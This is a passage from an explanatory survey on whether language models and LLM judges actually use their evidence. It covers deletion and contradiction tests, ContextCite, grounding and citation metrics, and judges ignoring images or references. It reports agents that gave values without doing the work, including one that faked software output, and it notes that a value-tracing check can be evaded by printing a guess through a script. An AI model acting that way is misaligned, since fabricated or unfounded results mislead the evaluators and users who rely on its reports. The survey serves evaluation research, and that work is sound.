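| Contradiction | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36/42 = 86% |

Before the test, the chance that an answer ignored the evidence was 40%. If the answer stays the same, that chance rises to only 55% when the evidence was deleted, but to 86% when it was contradicted. Changed answers are more informative in both tests. They had used the evidence 88% of the time after deletion (30 of 34) and 93% after contradiction (54 of 58).

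These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the fact is so familiar that a model that used the evidence also repeats its answer 90% of the time after deletion, the test is uninformative, and the chance that the answer ignored the evidence stays at 40%. If only 10 of the 100 answers ignored the evidence, an answer that stays the same after contradiction has only a 50% chance of being one of them. Repeating the deletion on the same question doesn't help much either, because a model that knows the dose will keep giving it.

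Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the contradiction test on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 800 questions using five retrieved passages. When an answer contained a number that also appeared in the passages, usually a date, the researchers changed that number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted an answer as coming from memory if the model repeated the original number. The share of answers counted this way ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it tended to rise with model size, reaching 13.3% for the largest.

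Their results also show that deletion can mislead. For 220 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number with no passages at all, yet when the passages contained a different number, it followed them in 191 cases. A tester who took an unchanged answer after deletion as proof that the model ignores its passages would have been wrong 87% of the time. There is still some doubt about whether the model relied on the passages for its original answers, since a model could follow a passage that disagrees with its memory and make little use of one that agrees.

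A model may also keep its answer after contradiction because it read the new evidence and rejected it. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% when they moved dates by 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The passages were equally easy to read, so the model was probably rejecting dates that looked wrong. A small, plausible change is therefore a better test than a dramatic one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models also resist contradiction more when a fact appeared often in their training data. It argues that the instructions matter too, since answering a question that begins "Based on this document" is a different task from answering one about the model's own knowledge.

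Replies from larger models may mention the conflict. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's reply gave both the altered number and the original one it had memorized, with a comment that the source seemed wrong. Such a reply shows that the model read the passage, but a program that only looks for the original number would count the answer as unchanged.

Abbas and colleagues also checked whether probabilities could identify answers from memory without a contradiction test. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Their best method compared the model's predictions for only the disputed number with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but mostly by detecting whether the model could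 already give the number without the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 on claims where the model could do this, which included 29 of the 35 it had answered from memory.

### Facts that appear more than once

Deletion and contradiction both fail if the tester misses a copy of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first changed numbers in the text of passages but not in their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029, and a model that answered "2016" from the heading looked as if it had answered from memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates of answering from memory.

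*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in long documents such as financial reports, which often repeat a figure in a chart, a table and a summary. In a sample from one widely used benchmark, about a fifth of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark marks as the evidence. The researchers gave four models six-page inputs containing such facts and covered either the marked location or every copy they had found. Of the answers that were correct with nothing covered, 76–94% stayed correct when only the marked location was covered, compared with 20–53% when all the copies they had found were covered.

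For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering one location made the answer seem not to depend on the fact, but covering all of them showed that it did. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so damage to the page alone doesn't explain the result. The percentages are uncertain because each model had only 25 to 32 such answers.

The remedy is to find every copy of the fact before masking. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies and check each one, then masked those it confirmed. With three open models, 32–38% of answers stayed correct, compared with 76–86% when they masked only the marked location. Even if the search found every copy, masking them all together would show only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model read.

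Different passages can also substitute for each other. Jain and Vedam found 51 questions for which the model had received two necessary passages. For seven of these, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. Testing one passage at a time would have missed that the answer depended on them.

### Estimating the effect of every sentence

Removing every possible combination of sentences would solve this problem, but a document with 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ combinations. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) tests a random sample of them and uses regression to estimate how much each sentence contributes to the answer.

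Each run deletes a random half or so of the sentences. The model doesn't write a new answer, and the method only calculates the probability *P* of the original answer given the sentences that remain. Let v_i be 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was deleted. ContextCite then fits the formula

ln(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side converts the probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, to a scale without limits. The weight w_i is the score of sentence *i*, and *b* is the estimate with every sentence deleted. The method chooses the weights by LASSO regression, which minimises

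sum of squared errors + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term pushes small weights to zero. Because usually only a few sentences affect an answer, this allows the method to work with far fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in a document, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

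The formula adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent a case where either of two sentences is enough. Suppose two sentences both give the dose, and the left side of the formula equals 3 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of 0. Regression over the four possible combinations, ignoring the λ term, gives each a score of 1.5. These scores are better and add up to the true effect of 3, but each is half what it would be if only that sentence gave the dose.

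Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran ContextCite on documents with repeated facts. The marked location scored about a third as much as a fact that appeared only once, while all the copies together scored about as much as that single fact. Prior knowledge causes a related problem, because the original answer stays likely whichever sentences the method deletes. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to detect answers produced from memory, its AUROC was 0.507, about the same as guessing.

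A newer method adds terms for combinations of sentences. In the example above, the formula 3v₁ + 3v₂ − 3v₁v₂ fits all four cases exactly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds such terms by fitting decision trees to the results of random deletions and extracting the most important combinations. On four datasets, the resulting formula predicted the effects of new deletions about 15–25% better than one with only separate effects. But the method needs many more runs. By the paper's rule, a text of 98 sentences would take between 1,300 and 5,200.

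### Removing a document from an agent's search

When a search agent reads several documents, each one can affect what it looks for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the answer. The first passage doesn't support the final answer by itself, but the agent needed it to find the passage that does.

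To measure such effects, they had an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions with up to four searches each. For each passage the agent had read, they went back to that point, deleted the passage and let the agent continue. This gave 23,322 comparisons. They then calculated a score for each passage:

causal usefulness = loss in answer quality + loss in the quality of the next search + extra turns needed

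They rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, so a passage with no effect scores 1.4. They also measured *static usefulness*, which is how much a passage improved a model's answer when the model saw only the question and that passage.

The rank correlation between static and causal usefulness was −0.026, so static usefulness barely predicted which passages affected the agent's run. About 36% of the passages scored above 1.4 for causal usefulness without improving the static reader's answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these *bridge documents*.

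The correlation was close to zero partly because only 3.3% of the passages improved the static reader's answer, which left little variation for the other measure to correlate with. The researchers point out that two unrelated measures with these distributions would put 35.6% of passages in the bridge group, so the observed 36% is not a separate finding. The correlation was still close to zero when they replaced the static reader with the scores of two retrieval systems.

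Chance may also explain many of the bridge documents. The average causal score was 1.391, slightly below the value for no effect, so overall, deleting passages helped the agent about as much as it hurt. An agent can take a different route after any small change to its input, and some of those routes will be worse by chance. Replaying the runs with nothing deleted would show how common this is. The better evidence for bridge documents is that names found mainly in relevant passages appeared in the agent's next search four times as often as names found only in irrelevant ones (6.1% against 1.5%). This fits the Lingle example, although it doesn't show how many passages worked that way.

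### Two hidden versions of the same question

Sometimes an agent answers without having obtained the evidence, and a tester can detect this from a record of what the agent read. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes Claude and GPT agents that ran scientific simulations to answer multiple-choice questions. The needed value appeared in the output they read in only 69–95% of the runs that gave correct numerical answers. In most of the remaining correct runs, the agent had picked the option closest to a number it did have.

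In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) built a test that distinguishes supported answers from lucky guesses. Each prompt shows a table of five candidates and asks which one qualifies, but one important value is missing. The prompt states that a missing value is unknown, and the model can make one tool call to look it up. Each prompt has two versions with identical visible text but different hidden values. In one version the value makes the obvious candidate correct, and in the other it means that no single candidate can be established. A model that names the obvious candidate without checking will therefore be right in one version and wrong in the other.

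A program can then identify unsupported answers without being given the version in use. It tries every possible value in the empty cell, and if the correct answer depends on the value, any firm answer given without checking is unsupported. On 64 such prompts, Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right and 10 wrong. When the program supplied the missing value after each unsupported answer, the model corrected all 10 errors and kept the 11 right answers. This raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 64 and the number of supported answers from 43 to 64.

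In a larger experiment, the same model gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 responses. Bronder continued each of these conversations in three ways. In all 33 cases, the model withdrew its answer when given evidence against it and kept it when given evidence for it. The model also kept every answer after a tool response of the same length that contained no information, so the extra turn alone did not prompt it to reconsider.

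The tables are artificial, and the method needs a program that can list the possible values of the missing data. It also can't catch a model that looks up the value and then ignores it. A second model, Gemma 4, called the tool in all 512 responses, so it never gave an unsupported answer of this kind, but the experiment didn't test how it used the results.

### Noise, unnatural inputs and cost

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the input is the same. In Bronder's larger experiment, 31 prompts produced at least one unsupported answer, and 29 of these did so in only one of two attempts. A tester should run both the original and the altered input several times. If the model answers "5 mg" in eight of ten runs with the letter and seven of ten without it, there is little sign that the letter mattered. Turning off random sampling helps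 but doesn't always make a model repeatable, and some services don't offer the option.

A changed input can also confuse a model because it looks unlike anything in its training. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) warns that blank images can have this effect, and that the difference between a model's predictions with a real image and a blank one is therefore not a causal effect of the evidence. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) makes a similar point about masks that destroy too much of an image. Replacing a dose with another plausible dose avoids most of this problem because the letter still looks normal.

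Edits that should not change the answer provide a further check. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested search agents with six kinds of edit in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. Paraphrasing the evidence or inserting an irrelevant sentence should not change the answer. Deleting a fact, or changing a value, a relationship or a word such as "all" or "none", should change it. Their best agent passed 92% of the paraphrase tests and an average of 69% of the tests that changed the meaning. Because it failed 8% of the paraphrase tests, it will sometimes change its answer after a deletion for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

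All these tests multiply the work of judging an answer. Testing one contradiction takes a careful edit and a second run, while removing each of 98 sentences in turn takes 98 extra runs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues needed about 23 replays per question and consider their method far too computationally demanding to use during training. Meng and colleagues made replays practical in training by testing only some of an agent's decisions and predicting the results for the rest. Even so, for the same number of original training runs, their method took about twice as much computation as rewarding the final answer alone.

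## Metrics that check an answer against its source, and what they miss

A person or a program can compare a finished answer with its source and decide whether the source supports it. This takes much less work than running the model again on altered evidence. It doesn't show whether the model used the source to produce the answer, but most automatic scoring of answers about documents works this way.

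### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Many of these scores, like the "according to this source" test, go back to the attributable to identified sources (AIS) standard, which Rashkin and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues automated the judgment with AutoAIS, which uses an entailment model, a classifier trained for natural language inference, with the source as the premise and the answer's statement as the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, in 2023, and Abbas and colleagues call its citation protocol the de facto standard. They also cite a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that only about half of the sentences written by generative search engines were fully supported.

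*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the procedure for agents that analyse data by writing and running code. A language model first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. A program then ranks pieces of the evidence by the numbers and words they share with each claim, and keeps the top few. Finally, a judge decides whether those pieces are enough to support the claim. It is instructed to treat missing, weak or contradictory evidence as no support.

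The share of claims that pass is the *grounding rate*. *Citation precision* and *citation recall* measure whether the answer's citations point to the right places:

grounding rate = claims that the evidence supports / all claims

citation precision = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with a citation that supports them / all claims

Suppose a model receives the clinic's letter, which gives the amlodipine dose as 5 mg, and a lab report, which gives a potassium level of 4.1. Neither mentions allergies. The model's answer makes three claims.

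| Claim | Citation | Does the evidence support it? | Is the citation correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day | Letter | Yes | Yes |
| The patient's potassium level is 4.1 | None | Yes, in the lab report | No citation |
| The patient has no allergies | Letter | No | No |

The grounding rate is 2/3, because the evidence supports the dose and the potassium level. Citation precision is 1/2, because one of the two citations is correct. Citation recall is 1/3, because only the dose has a correct citation. All three scores would be the same if the model had ignored the letter and guessed 5 mg.

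The score also depends on how the tester averages. Jin and colleagues pool the claims from all answers, so answers with more claims count for more. If one answer makes a single supported claim and another makes nine claims, only one of them supported, the pooled rate is 2/10, or 20%. Averaging the two answers' rates (100% and 11%) gives 56%.

### How weak answers can score well

An answer can get a high grounding rate by saying little, because the rate counts only the claims it makes. Jin and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained their 8-billion-parameter model without the stage where it learns from complete worked solutions. That model had a grounding rate of 95.0%, compared with 87.6% for the fully trained one, but its accuracy on TableBench, a set of questions about tables, was 6.2% instead of 73.6%. They therefore report the grounding rate alongside scores for correctness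 and completeness.

Easy citations can raise citation precision. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model answered three months and attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months". If the cited documents mention the novel, citation precision is 100%. Citation recall would reveal the missing citation if whoever splits the answer into claims treats the length of the coma as a separate claim.

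A grounding rate also depends on what counts as evidence. For ordinary data agents, Jin and colleagues gave the judge the whole record of the run, including the agent's own reasoning. If an agent makes up a figure in its reasoning and repeats it in the answer, the judge may count the figure as supported because it appears in the record.

Their own specialised agent instead records claims as it works, and the judge compares the answer with those claims. The software accepts a basic claim only if it refers to a variable that exists in the agent's code, but doesn't check that the claim describes the variable correctly. The best ordinary agent in the comparison, based on GPT-5.4, had a grounding rate of 78.5%, nine points below the specialised agent's. Some of that gap may come from the judge reading different material for each agent, rather than from the specialised agent using the data better.

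Within the specialised agent, where the material was all of the same kind, the metric did detect an effect of training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome lowered the grounding rate from 85.3% to 76.5% and the overall task score from 70.4 to 65.4.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, scores whole answers instead of single claims. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a request about it, and an instruction to answer using only that document. Judge models first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, so a model cannot score well by saying almost nothing (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). They then count an answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it.

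This is a much stricter standard than a grounding rate. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has a 97% chance of being supported, the whole answer passes only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

The first version used 1,719 prompts and three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives an early top score of 83.6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with ones they describe as significantly improved. The best score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two scores are not comparable because the judges changed, and the new ones may have been stricter.

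The same leaderboard has a test of factual questions that models must answer from memory.

| Model | Grounding in a document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on grounding (keeping to a document), although Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher on knowledge. Across all 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.28. A high grounding score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model could have answered from memory, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it did.

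### How accurate the checkers are

These metrics also depend on the checker reading correctly. Cheng and colleagues compared one of their judges with human annotators on a related task, finding contradictions in answers about images. The judge found 78% of the contradictions the annotators had marked, and the annotators agreed with 63% of the contradictions it reported.

Small trained checkers cost less to run but can miss plain contradictions. Abbas and colleagues tested one based on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those that write the answers, on claims from their contradiction test. The passages supported claims that gave the altered number, but none supported claims that repeated the original. A checker that compared the numbers should separate the two groups almost perfectly.

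The DeBERTa checker did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 for the six answering models, and neither did three other entailment models. Checking only the passage the model had cited did not help. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 cases where the model had answered from memory, and in 96.5% of the cited claims where it had followed the passages. Yet the checker gave the unsupported claims a higher average score, 0.33 compared with 0.21 for the supported ones.

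These results show that the checkers were bad at noticing a wrong number, usually a year. Abbas and colleagues argue that the cause is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, and a test of support then finds no mismatch. That can't explain these results, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so no passage agreed with the remembered number. The argument does apply to ordinary use, where passages are unaltered and often agree with the model's memory.

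### Citations added after the fact

Some systems are designed so that the model writes an answer and a separate step then searches for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations cannot show how the model reached its answer. When a model writes the answer and the citations together, the citations might reflect what it used, but the text doesn't guarantee that they do.

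To test this, they used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered real search questions using five retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", for which the model had cited a source, and pasted it onto the end of a different document. The phrase stated no fact there, so it gave the model no good reason to cite that document. They asked the question again with the altered document among the passages.

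The model made the same statement again in 63–70% of cases. Among these, how often it cited the altered document for the statement depended on the kind of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is common, and they report in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. But 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it does not estimate how many ordinary citations have this problem. Some of the 57% may also have been reasonable. A document about penguins that the model had already judged relevant might well support part of a statement about emperor penguins, which would help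 explain why the model cited random documents far less often.

The experiment also doesn't establish where the answers came from. The passage that the model first cited could still be among the five, so the model may have read the answer there and then cited the wrong document. The experiment does show that matching words can lead a model to cite a document that lacks the supporting fact.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism that fits this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to start a citation. One important signal was whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals.

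A 20% increase in the strength of the components that favour citation restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no change in accuracy. This suggests that citing a source and finding the answer are partly separate processes in the model. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and mostly from simple questions, each with a one-sentence document.

A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used a source. In Abbas and colleagues' contradiction test, the four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory and 93–98% of the claims that followed the passages.

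Even with a detector that does better than chance, warning users about suspect citations may not help. Let *c* be the cost of missing a claim from memory, divided by the cost of a false warning. Abbas and colleagues show that warnings are worthwhile only if

share of warnings that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a claim from memory is as bad as giving a false warning, warnings help only when more than half of them are correct. The highest share reached was 45%, because claims from memory were rare and the detector was weak. If a missed claim is five times as bad as a false warning, the threshold falls to 17%. With that weighting, warnings on about a third of the claims cut the weighted total of errors by 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for any model.

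### Checking what an agent found

An agent's log records the searches the agent made, the pages it read and the output of the code it ran. If a fact appears nowhere in the log, the agent cannot have taken it from the evidence. But finding the fact in the log doesn't prove that the evidence was used, because the agent may have answered from its prior anyway.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether search agents found the facts they needed. Each question is built from a chain of linked facts, so it comes with a list of those that lead to its answer. One question, about an academic journal, has seven, including the year a concert tour ended and the continents it visited. A judge model searches the retrieved text for the earliest passage that explicitly states each fact.

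To test the judge, human annotators reviewed 67 facts from 10 search runs. The judge was right about whether the retrieved text supported the fact in 91% of cases, and about which citation first supported it in 94%. With so few facts, its true accuracy on the first question could be from about 82% to 96%. The check covers only what the agent retrieved, not whether its answer depended on that text.

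An error rate of 9% matters most when nearly every claim has support. Suppose 95% of claims have support, and a judge correctly labels 91% of supported claims and 91% of unsupported ones. It will flag 13% of all claims as unsupported, and about two thirds of those flags will be wrong.

Luo and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect runs, using eight runs on each of 320 questions. The median correct run found 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for the median incorrect run. Correct runs clearly tended to find more evidence, but half of them found less than 42% of the facts that were supposed to lead to the answer. Some agents may have reached the answer by a different route, and the judge will have missed some facts that agents found. Other agents may have filled the gaps from memory.

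### Tracing a value to its origin

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) traces individual values in an agent's output. It uses the benchmark's reference answer, which the agent never saw, to identify the values that matter, then searches the log for each one. A value is *derived* if it appears in the output of code the agent ran, and *given* if it appears in the prompt or in a file the agent read. A value is *typed* if the agent wrote it by hand into a file or command, and *ungrounded* if it appears nowhere.

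GPT-5.5 judges any values that remain unclear, taking into account whether the task required the agent to compute them. It votes three times, and a run counts as clean unless at least two votes go against it.

The checks described so far cover different failures:

| Check | Unsupported claims | Fabricated values | Citations added after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding rate | Yes | Yes, unless the value matches the evidence or the agent's own notes count as evidence | No, if the source agrees |
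| Citation precision | Only if they have a citation | Only if they have a citation | No, if the source agrees |
| Citation recall | Yes, but it also marks down supported claims without a citation | Yes, unless a cited source happens to contain the value | No, if the source agrees |
| Search for the needed facts | No | No | Only if the agent never found the fact |
| Tracing values | No | Yes, unless the value went through code | No, if the agent read the source |

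Sediqin and colleagues applied their method to five agents on 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The share of runs in which an agent gave values without doing the work behind them ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 5 to 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This happened in 1 of the 22 Opus 5 runs that the benchmark had passed, and in 10 of the 21 passed runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers checked by hand all 63 flagged runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agreed with every verdict.

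In most of the flagged runs, the value matched the reference answer but had no source in the log, so it resembled a correct guess. In one run, the agent wrote that it could not run the required software and had built results by hand to resemble the software's output. In a few other runs, the agent copied a value from the prompt. On a medical task about genetic variants, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks with a number that it was required to compute but that the prompt had already stated. Sediqin and colleagues stress that a flag means only that they could not trace a computation, not that the agent meant to cheat.

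The method finds less on tasks with few values to trace. It flagged only 5–12% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, where agents often have to deliver working code. It would not detect code written just to pass the tests.

Sediqin and colleagues tested the method by inserting the reference value into runs it had cleared. When nothing in the log showed where the value came from, the method flagged 36 of 38 runs. When executed code wrote the value, it flagged only 2 of 45 and missed the planted value in the other 43. A script that prints a number produces the same kind of output as one that computes it, so the value looks derived. If developers used this check as a reward, a model could learn to evade it by running a script that prints its guess.

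## How judges themselves fall back on priors

Most of the metrics described so far rely on a judge that reads an answer and its source. The judge is usually a language model too, so it can reach a verdict without using the evidence. It may give an X-ray report a high score because the report reads well, or mark an answer wrong because the answer disagrees with what the judge learned in training.

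Developers can also run a blind baseline on a judge by withholding the evidence and checking whether its verdicts change. The results are harder to interpret than for an answering model, because the judge still sees the answers and can rightly give some of them low scores from the text alone, such as those that contradict themselves.

### Reward models that hardly need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets that pair each question about an image with better and worse answers. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open model that reads images and text, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score.

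The datasets differ in where the preferences come from. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated the answers. In POVID, the worse answer is a standard answer with invented details added. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected version counts as better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
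|---|---|---|---|
| Image in training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Image in training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No image in either | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Removing the image at test time lowered the reward models' accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. Random choice would rank half the pairs correctly, and after correcting for this in the same way as for the mirage score, the models kept 88–98% of their accuracy without the image.

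Relying on these text patterns would be acceptable if they also identified better answers in other datasets, but mostly they didn't. When Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the two datasets it had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID ranked every POVID pair correctly but only 47.8% of the RLHF-V pairs, slightly worse than chance. The amount of training data made little difference. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions scored 78.8% on the other two datasets, and one trained on 79,000 scored 79.3%.

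POVID shows how a dataset can create a shortcut. If a question asks for the colour of a bus and the standard answer is "The bus is red", the dataset's builders might create a worse answer by adding that a man with an umbrella is waiting beside it. If most of the worse answers contain such additions, a reward model can learn to penalise unrequested details without checking whether they are in the picture.

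Length is another clue. The preferred answer was the longer one in 32% of POVID's training pairs and 68% of RLHF-V's. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so the models had learned other patterns too.

To measure how much a reward model depends on these patterns, the researchers trained a text-only model on the same data and had it rank the pairs in a new dataset. They then compared the standard model's accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model got right and the pairs it got wrong:

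shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. It would be about zero if the two models' errors were unrelated. For example, if the text-only model ranks 60% of the new pairs correctly, a standard model with an overall accuracy of 68.1% and a gap of 39.5 points would be right on 84% of the pairs where the text patterns work and 44% of the pairs where they fail.

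Shortcuts may not cause all of the gap, because some pairs are hard or have a doubtful label, and both models will tend to miss those. However, the gap shrank in all six tests when the researchers gave more weight in training to pairs that were difficult for the text-only model, which suggests that shortcuts cause much of it.

### Prompted judges and black images

Many developers don't train a reward model and instead ask a general language model for a score. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 such judges on 1,804 examples. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, first with the real inputs and then with one of them changed. The researchers measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall:

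relative fall = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

If the score drops from 9 to 3, for example, the relative fall is 6/8, or 75%. A rise counts as zero. The table shows the average for six of the judges when the researchers replaced the image with a black or unrelated one, or replaced the question with an unrelated one.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
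|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| o3 | 28% | 34% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% | 99% |

All six judges lowered their scores when the answer did not fit the question, but the scores from OpenAI's three models depended much less on the image. At GPT-5.1's average drop, an answer rated 9 with the real image would still get about 7.5 with a black one. The black image may have had no effect on GPT-4.1 mini's scores, because the measure counts only drops and so comes out slightly above zero even when scores vary at random.

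A judge might treat a black image as a failed upload and assess the text alone. That explanation is less plausible for an unrelated image, because the judge can see that the answer describes something else. Yet GPT-5.1 deducted only 30% of the possible points when the image was unrelated.

Gemini 3 Pro did well as a judge when Lee, Park and Im attached a black image, but it invented a Texas licence plate when Asadi and colleagues attached no image. Because the tests differed in this way, the results do not show that Gemini 3 Pro is more careful as a judge than when it answers questions.

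A judge can also read an image correctly and then fail to apply what it saw. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that identify something correctly when asked about it directly, but then accept a plausible answer that gets it wrong. Their accuracy dropped substantially when an answer misdescribed the image but reasoned well from that description. One possible cause is that judges often write a long assessment before giving a score, and by then, according to *MJ1* (2026), their attention to the image has weakened considerably.

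A blind baseline, in which a judge grades answers without seeing the images, is informative only if nothing else changes. *The Cost of Language* (2026) describes a check of 79 answers that a new method had corrected. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 93.7% of the corrections when it saw the images and 48.1% when it didn't. But the two runs also used different reasoning settings and output limits, so the paper warns that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image.

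### Judges that overrule the reference answer

For questions with a short answer, developers often give the judge a reference answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it. This seems to require only comparing the two answers, with no outside knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones to test whether judges actually make this comparison.

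In one of their examples, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell. A judge that follows the swapped reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". With the original reference, it should do the opposite. The researchers tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets and calculated

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

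In a *random swap*, the new reference is an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, taken from another question. In a *plausible swap*, the new reference is a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to fit the question. The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, random swap | Accuracy gap, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
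| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 16.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 16.5 points |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 10.4 points |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 points |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 points |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to chance, because it rejected most answers of both kinds. It accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, and it correctly rejected 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted it. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would have accepted the true answers, so GPT-4o seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and its knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference, accepting 77% of the true answers that contradicted it.

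Further tests support the idea that the judges' own knowledge causes these errors. When the researchers replaced a reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was larger when the swapped name was famous than when it was obscure. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, which judges probably know less well.

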